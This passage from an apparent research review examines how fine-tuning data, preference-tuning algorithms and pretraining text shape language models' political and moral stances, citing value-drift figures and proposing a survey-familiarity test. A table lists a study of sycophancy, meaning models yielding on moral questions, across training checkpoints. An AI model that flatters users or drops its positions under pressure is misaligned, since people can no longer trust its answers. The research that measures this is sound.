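After Llama 3 3B was trained on WildChat, the average probability of neutral answers on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first 9% of training. After training on Alpaca, the probability of neutral answers barely changed, while that of supportive answers rose by 0.15. These shifts matched the leanings of the datasets. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

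Both runs started from the same base model, so the fine-tuning data must have caused the difference between them. Neither dataset's developers had set out to teach values.

The researchers then compared three algorithms (PPO, DPO and SimPO) for preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how much the probability of a supportive answer changed after training on UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset.

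| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues understate these changes by calling them minimal. The two largest exceed the 0.15 increase on immigration from fine-tuning on Alpaca, which they count as a value drift. Their broader explanation is still plausible. They argue that the better and worse answers in standard preference datasets usually take the same position and differ mainly in style, so the model learns little about which position to take.

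To test this, they generated 9,453 pairs of opposing answers. When the supportive answer was always preferred, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. Preference tuning can therefore change a model's positions a lot, depending on the data and the algorithm.

This study comes closest to the full method within post-training because it combines a search of the fine-tuning data with repeated value scores. However, the researchers searched by topic and did not determine when the model trained on each matching example. They also did not study pretraining.

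A side result from *The One-Word Census* (2026) suggests how pretraining and fine-tuning could both matter. The study asked models for one-word answers in 96 categories and compared them with the answers of 105 other models. Olmo 3.1 32B gave the most popular answer 23% of the time as a base model and 54% after fine-tuning, with little change afterwards. But when the comparison was limited to the other models' top answers, the base models tested already ranked the most popular one first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more likely to give answers they already favoured. The study did not ask about values, so it is unclear whether they follow the same pattern.

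### Dated exposure, so far only for facts

Researchers have already worked out when models see factual knowledge during training. Biderman and colleagues did this for arithmetic and trivia. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) describes a tool that searches OLMo's training batches and counts how often a subject and an object, such as a country and its capital, occur in the same sequence up to a given checkpoint.

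The study then tested whether a simple linear rule inside the model maps the subject to the object. It followed OLMo 7B from 41 billion training tokens to step 550,000 and found that such rules work reliably once the average count for a type of fact is high enough. The value studies do not include such a count.

The table shows what each study contributes to the three links.

| Study | Corpus search | Dated exposure | Value scores |
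|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues (Supreme Court cases) | Keywords for each case | No | Survey answers of finished models |
| Ceron and colleagues | Random sample, sorted by stance | By training stage only | Policy stances, at four stages for Olmo 3 |
| *One Model, Many Morals* | Phrases from the model's responses | By training stage only | Moral judgements of finished models |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Fine-tuning data, by topic | By dataset only | Stances at many post-training checkpoints |
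| *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* | No | No | Yielding on moral questions, 741 checkpoints |
| Reblitz-Richardson | No | No | Internal directions only, 37 checkpoints |
| Yu and colleagues | No | No | MFQ-2 and PVQ answers under intervention |
| *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* | Pairs of terms | Up to each checkpoint | None; facts only |
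| Biderman and colleagues | Relevant terms | Up to each checkpoint | None; arithmetic and trivia |

### Broad text or familiar surveys

These results could mean that a model's values come mostly from the broad mix of text it trains on, that its survey scores partly reflect familiarity with surveys, or both. If the first explanation is right, scores should follow the leaning of ordinary documents. Researchers can test the second by comparing scores on original and reworded items.

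The strongest support for the first reading comes from experiments that changed ordinary text and left surveys out. For example, Tice and colleagues added documents about AI behaviour, and Biderman and colleagues swapped pronouns. Both changes affected how models answered. The political correlations also support this reading, but they can't separate one corpus from another.

Bhatia and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a small dataset can quickly change which positions a model expresses, so a finished chatbot's values don't come from the pretraining mix alone. In Olmo 3, the base model, the later versions and the fine-tuning data all lean the same way on most policies, so Ceron and colleagues' correlations can't show how much each stage contributed to the finished model's positions.

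The second reading has much less direct evidence. The recall tests by Han and colleagues show that many closed models can recall the BFI and the PVQ well, but not that this changes their scores. None of the open-model studies compared a survey's original items with reworded ones in a model whose exposure to the survey was known, so they would not have detected an effect of familiarity on scores.

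For now, the broad mix of training text, together with fine-tuning, is the better-supported explanation of models' political and moral positions in general. This explanation is less certain for scores on a famous questionnaire such as the PVQ, because the political studies used court cases and policy statements, which probably appear online with a scoring key less often.

Ceron and colleagues' materials include the original wording and three paraphrases of 239 statements, and Olmo 3's training data is public. With fairly little work, a researcher could search that data for each original statement, then check whether the gap between original and paraphrase is larger for statements with matches. The voting advice websites probably published many statements in other languages first, so the English versions may have few exact matches. In that case, the existing results would come close to the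 evidence needed for the first reading, because they would be answers to a survey whose wording the model had hardly ever seen.
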